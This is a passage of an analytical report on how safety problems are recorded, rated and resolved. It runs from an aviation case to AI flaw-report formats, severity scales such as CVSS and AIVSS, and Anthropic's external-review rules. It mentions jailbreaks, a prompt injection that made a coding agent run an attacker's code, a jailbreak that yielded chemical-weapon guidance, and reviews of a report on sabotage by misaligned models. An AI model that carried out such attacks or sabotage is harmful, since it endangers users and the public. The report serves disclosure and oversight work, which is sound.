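Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, named the missing alert as one of nine contributing factors in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. On the aircraft's previous flight, one of its sensors was miscalibrated by about 21 degrees, but the alert did not appear. The crew therefore could not report it, and the mechanics who worked on the aircraft that night lacked a clue that pointed to the sensor.

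The case shows that a developer could find a gap between its software and its own requirements, judge it harmless and defer the repair for about three years, while the regulator and most of the aircraft's pilots did not know about it. Boeing had in effect treated the problem as what the later guidance calls functional. It is less clear whether that was the wrong class. A Boeing safety board reached the same conclusion after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA's own review board rated the issue low risk, although the agency said that telling operators earlier would have reduced confusion. Boeing described the alert as supplementary information that pilots did not need to fly safely. The KNKT's finding was mainly about mechanics, whose needs are easily missed when a problem is classified by what pilots need.

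The case does not show that the missing alert caused the crashes. In both accidents, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor that was giving false readings. The alert would not have stopped MCAS or told the pilots how to stop it. It might have helped the Lion Air mechanics find the bad sensor before the plane's last flight, but nobody can know.

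The later guidance alone would not have brought the problem to the FAA in 2017 either, because Boeing found it after the aircraft had been approved, and an open problem report is defined as one still open at approval. GE Aviation's British arm called this definition too restrictive during the consultation, but EASA kept it because regulators ask for and assess the reports at approval. A problem found later should still go through the company's own process, and it would appear on the list if it was still open when the company next sought approval for a change.

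### Releasing an AI model with open findings

An AI developer could attach a similar list of open findings to a new model, giving each finding's class, the conditions in which it occurs, and the reason for releasing the model anyway. The list wouldn't have to be public. Aviation's summaries go to the companies affected and, on request, to the regulator. A developer could likewise give the full list to its evaluators and business customers and keep the details of working attacks out of the system card.

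The rule for suppliers suits AI well, because many customers build products that the model's developer knows little about. The virus filter described at the beginning failed in 5% of attempts. That failure might matter little in a shopping assistant that only discusses orders, but a great deal in a research tool for biologists. A developer following the aviation rule would put the finding in the more serious class unless it had confirmed with customers that their own safeguards worked. When SecureBio had to cut the scope of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, the parts it left out could have gone on the list as potentially significant until they were tested.

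The classes themselves would be much harder to borrow. An engine maker and an aircraft manufacturer can discuss whether a fault is "major" because their industry has agreed on what a major failure is. AI developers and evaluators have no shared set of failure conditions, so two of them could use "significant" for very different dangers. The entry for conditions is also a problem. PR-212 occurs only when the temperature data has a gap of a certain length, and no pilot is trying to produce one. But people who want a chatbot's help with a virus will search for any conditions that defeat the filter, including ones no tester has tried.

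In aviation, a manufacturer that leaves a significant problem open has to persuade an authority that the aircraft is still safe enough to approve. In the United States, an AI developer can release a model without any regulator's approval. A developer that kept a similar list of open problems would itself classify the findings, write the justifications and decide whether they were good enough. It would also need to repeat this process after release, because users and outside researchers keep finding new ways to misuse a model.

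## Report formats for AI flaws and evaluation results

Before a developer can decide how to respond to an outsider's finding, its engineers have to reproduce the problem and work out who should deal with it. This is harder for a chatbot than for aircraft software. People reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and an engineer may need to know which one the outsider used. Developers also update the models they host without showing users a version number. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) pointed out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem after a fix.

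*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors, proposes a standard form called the AI Flaw Report. The paper also covers the support the form would need: legal protection for people who file reports, programs to receive the reports, and a center to pass them on.

### The AI Flaw Report

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel list the main contents of a flaw report: the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags. Software fills in some fields on submission, and others are optional.

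For the virus filter that failed in 5% of attempts, the evaluator would name the chatbot and give the time of each attack. The times partly make up for missing version numbers, because the developer can look up what it was running at each one. The description would explain how the evaluator spread each request over several messages. The policy field is necessary because a model's output is rarely wrong in itself. A chatbot is allowed to explain how viruses replicate, so the evaluator has to cite the rule against helping people grow dangerous ones. The tags help the developer decide which reports to deal with first.

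For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel also recommend reporting how often relevant prompts produce the bad result. Twenty bad results in 400 attempts and one in 20 both give a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8% for the larger test and from about 1% to 24% for the smaller one. If the developer changed the filter after the smaller test and then measured a rate of 10%, it could not tell whether the change had made things worse.

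Someone who fills in the form may still be afraid to send it, because terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading of these terms covers ordinary safety testing. The paper therefore proposes a *safe harbor*, a promise by the developer not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its testing rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reports that the co-authors also want protection against punitive account bans.

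Developers would also run disclosure programs that let people report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduced and fixed them. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. The programs would cover safety problems as well as security holes, and could pay bounties.

The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that affect several developers' models. An attack that works on one model often works on similar ones, but a researcher may report it to only one company. The center would pass the report to every affected developer, to companies that host the models or build on them, and to government agencies. The public would learn of it after a delay set by the center. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could automate the routing. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3".

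According to Stanford HAI, the center would also serve as a public clearinghouse for developers' efforts to address flaws. It would then need to record a separate status for each developer, since one company might fix a shared flaw while another accepts the risk and a third rejects the report.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and several of the same co-authors have since built a working form, released in July 2026. To design it, they surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Among the forms they reviewed, OpenAI's security bounty form had 7 fields, while MITRE, a US research nonprofit, had 53 on its form for reporting attacks on AI systems. Reporters wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detailed ones. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most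 forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the submission ends and the website shows guidance on contacting the right authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which fields appear next. The website then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can keep or send to any of several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. One of the coordinating bodies is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988.

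The sample report that Longpre and colleagues published shows that a filled-in form can still mislead. It describes an attack that recovers part of a model's weights through its API. The system field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", but the description names only OpenAI's ada and babbage. Software that routes reports by the system field would attach this one to a model for which the description gives no specific result. The sample also rates the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without giving the number of attempts.

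Duplicate reports are also likely to be a problem. Security researchers who tried early versions warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. The developer would then have to decide whether fifty reports describe one finding or several, and its count of fixed flaws would depend on that decision.

### Vulnerability identifiers and incident reports

Software security has had a shared numbering system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), since 1999. Each CVE record has a unique number, and companion systems identify the affected product, classify the weakness and score its severity. The program had about 327,000 records by April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Almost all concern ordinary software, and in 2024 Cattell and colleagues could point to only two for machine learning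 systems.

They argue that models fit the CVE system badly because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. For example, an easy method for getting any spam email past a filter warrants a CVE record, but a single missed email does not. Flaws in the software around a model fit more easily. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites a security advisory for the code editor Cursor about a flaw that let planted instructions make its AI agent run an attacker's code. This is clearly a security hole, whatever the model's usual error rate.

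Cattell and colleagues proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*, an equivalent for AI models of the coordinated vulnerability disclosure used in software security. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope that the developer would document in an extended model card. An automated process would check that the reported problem occurs, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Organizers tried much of this at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker convention, where participants filed statistically valid reports and a panel ruled on disagreements.

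The panel is the most useful part of the proposal for tracking, because a reporter can turn to it when the developer rejects a finding. The definition of a flaw is weaker, because it depends on a document the developer writes, and a developer that promises less is accountable for less. Adding common but unforeseen uses to a model's scope, as proposed, wouldn't prevent this.

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, so a finding from a test before release would not qualify as an incident. The AI Incident Database gathers its cases mainly from news media. The Netherlands and some other countries use the OECD's reporting framework to share information internally. The database and the framework also cover hazards, which are conditions that may lead to an incident. Most evaluators' findings would belong in this category.

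### Standards for reporting evaluations

A flaw report is for people who can fix a problem, while an evaluation report mostly helps outsiders judge a claim about what a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. It should also explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before deployment. *EvalCards* (2025), another framework for evaluation reporting, draws on a review of shortcomings that earlier researchers identified.

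Under STREAM, the developer leaves dangerous detail out of the public report, gives it to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This sensible method could also work for a finding that contains a working attack.

The standard also calls for developers to describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. An evaluator's objection could therefore appear in a STREAM report, but the developer could meet the standard by describing it without acting on it.

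### Which fields are missing

Longpre and colleagues compared the 12 systems across 29 kinds of information, including the reporter's name and the access an attacker would need. The table shows these alongside FLARE-AI, CVE records and STREAM.

| What tracking needs | Information compared in the survey | FLARE-AI | CVE record | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique identifier | None | Yes | Yes | None |
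| Model version | Model name, sometimes more | Yes | Product and affected versions | Exact version |
| Reproduction rate | Prevalence and steps to reproduce | Optional statistics | None | Number of runs and uncertainty |
| Severity | Seriousness of the issue | Reporter's rating | Numerical score | Overall conclusion about risk |
| Owner of the repair | Only the system's developer or deployer | Receiving organization or team | None | None |
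| Developer's response | None | None in the sample report | Link to an advisory, if there is one | None, apart from disagreements |
| Status | None | Only through links to recipients' systems | Status of the record, not of the repair | None |
| Closure evidence | None | None in the sample report | Sometimes the number of a fixed version | None |

The formats describe a problem reasonably well but are poor at recording what happened to it, partly because a reporter cannot know the developer's decision when filing the report. NASA's sample log for small projects solves this by allowing the report to be updated over time. AI developers probably keep similar records in their internal trackers, but the outsider who reported the flaw can't see them.

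FLARE-AI could narrow this gap. Its technical notes describe how recipients could send status updates back to reporters, and one of the formats it supports has the labels "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated". But FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so each recipient would keep its own version of the record. The label "remediated" also does not show who checked the repair or how many times they retried the attack.

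Severity is a less obvious gap because most of the formats have room for it. But a reporter's rating may not be comparable with the developer's, and many other forms lack FLARE-AI's separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society.

### Findings that are not about a single flaw

An evaluator might use the FLARE-AI form to report the earlier objection that "nearly all" rests on attacks the developer's own staff invented. The evaluator would answer that no harm has occurred and that no attacker could use the objection, and the form would probably treat it as a hazard. The system field would be hard to fill in because the developer's argument may depend on two models, a filter, and a team that suspends accounts. The evaluator could only list the pages of the risk report to read under steps to reproduce.

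The severity rating would be the most misleading entry, because it concerns harm and not how far the objection undermines the developer's conclusion.

A useful record of this objection would identify the exact claim and document version, the disputed evidence, the conclusions that rely on it, and the evidence that would settle the dispute. STREAM comes closest to this format because it calls for developers to state what would falsify their conclusions. METR's itemized reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are another partial model. The record would also need links to related findings, like those in aviation's open problem reports, because objections, like the problems in those reports, can combine.

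Report formats that rely on a prompt to reproduce the flaw also don't suit failures in a developer's practice. If the company stopped testing its filter in March, the evidence is a missing set of test results, and no prompt will reproduce the failure.

### Which developers accept reports, and what they do with them

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and about half addressed AI vulnerabilities. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. OpenAI's policy at the time excluded model safety issues from its security bounty because they were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

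Among the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on response or resolution times, compared with 31% of the others. Across the sample, these commitments ranged from 90 days to "as soon as possible". The study did not examine whether companies kept them.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies limited these routes to researchers who had been accepted into a bounty program and had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic also had a channel for hacking-related jailbreaks that anyone could use. People who used it could tell other affected developers and, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, publish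 their findings. Google directed users to feedback buttons in its products, which did not confirm that reports had been received.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both had discouraging experiences reporting flaws to developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He found that developers listened to him but disputed severity, set their own timetables for fixes and gave no guarantee of acting. Both are campaigning for better disclosure, and a single unanswered email doesn't show how xAI usually handles reports. Still, Gleave's account is notable because he has contacts at these companies that most researchers lack.

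It is unclear how many reported flaws developers fix, or how fast, partly because of nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, so researchers cannot freely pool their records to count fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time each developer takes to fix them.

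FLARE-AI is too new to fill this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several of the organizations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. But its designers have tested it only in trial sessions with researchers, and they have not yet studied how it affects reporting rates or how quickly developers handle reports.

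## Severity scales for AI findings

Most formats for reporting AI flaws have a severity field, but the ratings in it can mean very different things. Severity ratings help a developer with forty open findings decide which to work on first and who should hear about each one. An engineer can handle a confusing error message alone, but an executive should know if a safeguard against weapons questions is failing. The ratings also help the developer decide whether a finding is bad enough to delay a model's release. However, people often use them as if they also measured likelihood or priority.

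### Severity, likelihood and priority

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 500 requests for help with a dangerous topic, and the safeguard that should block them lets 10 through (2%). Severity is how much harm the answers could do. Likelihood is the chance that someone gets such an answer and does the harm. It differs from the 2% rate partly because users can retry. If the company suspends accounts after three blocked requests, a user has about a 6% chance of getting an answer with one account but more than 50% with 12. Severity is the same in both cases. Likelihood also depends on how many people want to misuse the chatbot, which testing the safeguard can't reveal.

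Priority is the order in which the developer addresses findings. It depends on severity and likelihood, but also on effort and timing. A team may reasonably spend an hour on a moderate flaw today and leave a severe one until next week, when the retrained safeguard will be ready to test.

Software companies often confuse severity with risk. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used severity score for software flaws. FIRST warns that CVSS does not measure risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that critics have nevertheless found companies using the score directly as a risk rating.

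### How CVSS scores a software flaw

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. The *base score* covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every installation. Users can adjust it for current threats and for their own systems, though many don't. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics, most of which have numerical weights:

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
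| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker can strike from | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
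| Scope | Whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's security scope | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How badly the attack exposes data, corrupts it or stops the system from working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation as:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

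Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability sub-scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. It is zero if the impact is zero. If the scope is changed, the formula is slightly different and the score is usually higher.

For example, a flaw in a document reader might let a malicious file take over the computer when someone opens it. The attack vector is local, the complexity is low, the attacker needs no privileges, a user has to open the file, and all three kinds of impact are high. These ratings give an impact score of 5.87 and an exploitability score of 1.83, for a base score of 7.8. CVSS scores below 4 are rated low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

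The CVSS calculation doesn't account for injury or death. Version 4.0 added a supplemental metric for safety and labels that show whether a score includes threats and local conditions, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). However, supplemental metrics don't change the score.

### Adapting security scores to AI

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has developed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from 2026, starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do. A flaw that exposes a database is worse, for instance, if the agent can read the data, understand it and email it to a competitor. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and how much its behavior varies for identical inputs. The score is then:

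Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

AIVSS makes it harder to tell serious flaws apart. In the first eight of OWASP's ten worked examples, three flaws are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. High scores are expected because OWASP chose examples of serious risks and assumed weak protections. But OWASP also tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a developer with these eight flaws would have to treat seven of them as equally severe.

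The mitigation factor has the opposite problem. When an assessor calls the protections strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, so even the maximum of 10 falls to 6.7, which rates as medium. Rolls-Royce raised a similar objection to letting mitigations lower the class of an aviation problem. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments.

The formula also produces odd results for very minor flaws. If an agent's factors add up to 8, a demonstrated flaw with a CVSS score of zero, meaning no impact at all, would get 7.8. Such a high score is misleading for a harmless flaw. OWASP argues that a large uplift on a low base score is a sign to restrict the agent rather than patch the flaw, which is sensible advice for a flaw that does some damage.

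Microsoft uses separate systems to assess security flaws and harmful content in its AI products. It published its first supplement on rating machine-learning security problems in 2019 (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues). Under its current classification, a planted instruction that makes a model hand over another user's data is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click. For harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, without rating its severity. It considers how detailed the model's answer is and how easily people could find the information elsewhere. It also concentrates on finished services, so an evaluator's finding about an unreleased model might not be in scope.

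Researchers have also built scales for jailbreaks. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, scores a refusal as zero. Any other answer gets a score from 0 to 1, the average of ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. This separates jailbreaks that produce useful instructions from those that produce confident nonsense. But the score doesn't depend on the subject, so detailed instructions for shoplifting and for making a nerve agent could both get the top score.

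### Scales based on harm

NASA's five levels and aviation's failure grades are based on what could happen to people or to the mission. AI developers can grade findings the same way, but they have to estimate how much harm a model would add to what people could already do with a textbook. For instance, Microsoft's scope for weapons content covers only answers with information that is not readily available to the public.

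Developers make similar judgments about whole models when they set capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Capability thresholds and severity scales for findings can use the same words to mean different things. A "critical" bug in CVSS may affect one company's server, while a "Critical" capability in OpenAI's framework could endanger thousands of people. The two ratings are still connected, because a gap in a safeguard matters much more once the model behind it has crossed a threshold. A developer that announces a crossing should therefore rate its open safeguard findings again.

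### METR's scale for weaknesses in an argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each disagreement by its effect on the report's key conclusion, which was that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR defined three levels:

- A *minor issue* is very unlikely to change the key conclusion.
- A *significant issue* introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of one, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
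- A *critical issue* is severe enough that it is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR also labels each disagreement as a problem with the reasoning or with the information provided, and separately records whether it agrees with each claim. Readers can therefore see when METR accepts a claim but thinks the developer argued for it badly. CVSS cannot record this distinction because it scores flaws in products, not in arguments.

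The ratings depend on what the developer concluded. An objection that would overturn "the risk is negligible" might barely affect "the risk is low". This gives developers a good reason not to overclaim, but also a reason to write vague conclusions, which are hard for any single objection to change. METR's definitions also cover one disagreement at a time, so a reviewer who thought several significant issues were critical together would have to raise the combination as a separate issue.

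### One finding on all three scales

Suppose experts examine the chatbot's 10 answers and decide that two would really help someone trying to kill many people. Anyone with a free account can use the chatbot. The developer's risk report had assumed that up to 5% of such requests would get useful answers and concluded that the risk was low even at that rate.

Under CVSS 3.1, the attack vector is network, the attacker needs only low privileges, no other user is involved and the scope is unchanged. The impact is harder to rate, because the attack exposes no private data and the chatbot keeps working. An assessor could treat the forbidden answer as a small loss of integrity, which gives a score of 4.3. An assessor who also treated the safeguard's randomness as a condition beyond the attacker's control would rate the attack complexity as high, which gives a score of 3.1. A third could reasonably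 find no impact on any system, which gives a score of zero.

| Scale | Rating | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 3.1 | 4.3, medium (or 3.1, or 0) | The attack also exposes other users' data |
| NASA's harm scale | Catastrophic, because people could die | Experts find that the answers give no real help |
| METR's scale | Minor at most, because the report allowed for worse | The report's conclusion relied on the safeguard blocking everything |

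CVSS measures damage to a computer system, NASA's scale measures harm to people or a mission, and METR's measures how much a finding weakens an argument. The CVSS score would be the same if the chatbot had sworn at the user instead of helping with a weapon. METR's rating would rise to critical if the report had concluded that the risk was negligible solely because no dangerous request could get through, even if the chatbot were unchanged.

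If a developer sorted its repairs by METR's scale, this safeguard would be near the bottom of the list because the developer had predicted the failures in its own report. A harm scale alone wouldn't work either, since it doesn't apply to objections to an argument. A log that covers both kinds of finding should probably have separate fields for possible harm and for effect on a conclusion.

### How well raters agree

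Severity ratings are less useful if they depend on who does the rating. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four flaws from a set of eight. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is around 0 when raters agree no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local", which gave a coefficient of 0.33. For one in Adobe's Acrobat document reader, about 60% chose "local" and 40% chose "network", which gave a coefficient of 0.21. The researchers considered agreement poor in both cases. The official guidance favors "network" for Chrome and "local" for Acrobat, so a large minority got each one wrong.

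These results probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary use, because the researchers chose metrics that experts had already found troublesome. Disagreement about a metric may also leave the severity band unchanged. Changing the document-reader example from "local" to "network" raises its score from 7.8 to 8.8, but both scores are in the "high" band. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, with 384 participants, compared bands and found that participants' ratings fell into a different band from those in the US government's vulnerability database 38% of the time.

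People also rate the same flaw differently at different times. Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of these people gave different severity ratings. If changing one rating out of four was enough for a person to be counted, and changes were independent, then about one rating in four would have changed.

Most of the inconsistency in CVSS scores seems to arise when assessors choose metric values for a real flaw, rather than from the formula that turns those values into a score. The experts who maintain CVSS designed the formula to reproduce their own judgments, and it does so closely. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, had 12 of these experts compare 66 combinations of metric values that cover 90% of the flaws in the government database. The formula's scores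 differed from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' pooled opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

There is evidence that people can agree on whether an AI safeguard failed. Three experts who labeled responses as jailbroken or not for JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, agreed about 95% of the time. But a yes-or-no question is much easier than rating severity, and studies of agreement about the severity of AI flaws seem to be rare.

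OWASP's examples suggest that AIVSS assessors would often disagree. Its criteria reserve the top self-modification mark for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. Yet one example gives that mark to a public-relations agent because it retrieves text from a database that an employee has poisoned. Another assessor could easily give this agent zero, which would lower the overall score from 8.9 to 8.4. The severity band would stay the same, but self-modification is one of ten factors, and assessors could differ on several of them.

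CVSS users had particular trouble scoring *security deficiencies*, which are missing protections that make an attack easier but do no damage alone. The specification implies a score of zero, but the experts Wunder and colleagues consulted said that people score them across a very broad range. Many AI findings are similar. For example, if a developer stops testing one of its three safeguards, that alone does not cause an attack, and assessors could disagree widely about how much it matters.

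### Why ratings of AI findings change

Even a careful rating of an AI finding can be out of date within months. Ratings can also vary by chance. If a safeguard's true failure rate is 2%, repeating a 500-request test could easily produce anything from 4 to 17 failures, or 0.8% to 3.4%, so a scale with a cutoff at 3% would sometimes give the same safeguard different ratings. Answers also vary in how dangerous they are, and an evaluator who makes more attempts is more likely to see an unusually dangerous one. A rating based on the worst answer therefore tends to rise with the size of the test, even if the model hasn't changed.

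New information can also change a rating. METR lowered one issue from significant to minor after Anthropic privately sent more evidence, and published both the original rating and the reason for the change. This is good practice because readers who saw only the final rating wouldn't know that the published report alone had left METR with a more serious doubt.

Ratings also become outdated when the developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguard. Anthropic's sabotage report partly addresses this by listing "load-bearing" claims that must remain true for its assessment to apply to other models in the near future. A severity rating could come with a similar list, and the developer would rate the finding again whenever a claim stopped being true.

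How a model is deployed can affect a finding's severity as much as what the model can do. In OWASP's examples, the same choices that gave the invented chatbot a score of 4.3 under CVSS 3.1 give 5.3 under CVSS 4.0. If the chatbot only answers questions and its agentic factors add up to 2, its AIVSS score is 6.2, or medium. If a customer builds the same model into an agent whose factors add up to 8, the score is 8.9, at the top of the high band. Similarly, METR wanted Anthropic's list to include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be less thorough than Anthropic's. The developer can't see a change in deployment in its own test results, so it would have to keep track of who its customers are and what they are building.

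## What developers' safety frameworks say they will do with outside results

A severity rating has little effect unless someone is required to act on it. The obvious place to set that requirement is a developer's *frontier safety framework*, its published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, both normally leave the final decision to the company's own leaders, whatever an outside evaluator has found.

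Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has about two pages on outside review. They cover who the reviewers should be, what they should see and what they should write about, but they don't require Anthropic to reply.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, other employees criticize it, and the company "usually" asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. They also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. Afterward, they share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic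 and elect some of its directors.

The policy also provides for a more formal *external review*. The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments should cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. The reviewer also judges the redactions in the public version, including whether any hide information that matters to a disagreement.

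| Question | Anthropic's rule | Operative words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When must there be an external review? | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks | "upon the LTBT's request" |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval | "obtain the approval of the LTBT" |
| Can the review stop a release? | Not by itself; executives receive outside comments if there are any | "any available external feedback" |
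| Who decides? | The chief executive and the RSO, with one exception | "ultimate determination" |
| Does the public see the review? | Normally, but the Trust can ask for a private one | "a written report that is made public" |
| Must Anthropic answer in writing? | No | None |
| What if the two sides disagree? | The reviewer explains why, and Anthropic's decision stands | "the reasons for any such disagreements" |

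The exception concerns *marginal risk*, the danger a company's models add to what other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its marginal risk being low, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report too.

### When a review is compulsory

Unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if the report meets both conditions in the table. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Trust can decide whether redactions are significant. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

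The other condition is much harder to meet. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and will speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a 9-fold gain in effective scale each year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9²). A year with a 50-fold gain would be only about 1.8 times the normal pace and wouldn't count.

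Under version 3.4, Anthropic would also not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Outside reviewers might well want to examine that situation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, had already described "highly capable", the wording in the February version, as a very high bar.

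As of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic seems not to have reached the threshold at which it needs a reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests had also stopped registering improvements, so Anthropic has to judge partly without them whether it has crossed the threshold.

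### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's unused power

The Trust can ask for a review even if Anthropic hasn't crossed any threshold. It gained this power, and the power to approve reviewers, when version 3.2 took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its power to request a review for the August report, and that in the Trust's position he would use it next time. The RSP confirms that the Trust has this power. The Next Web also reported that the Trust had not requested a review, but it and Mowshowitz were both writing about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), so they are probably not independent sources. The Trust can also request a private review, so outsiders would depend on Anthropic or the trustees to tell them if it did.

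Two outside organizations reviewed parts of the August report without a request from the Trust. METR examined the section on misalignment, and SecureBio examined the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. These don't appear to be the formal reviews described in the RSP, which lets formal reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. SecureBio needs approval to publish, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). If the Trust had requested a public review, the reviewer would have had more freedom, and Anthropic's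 executives could not have picked the reviewer without the trustees' consent.

### What happens to a reviewer's objection

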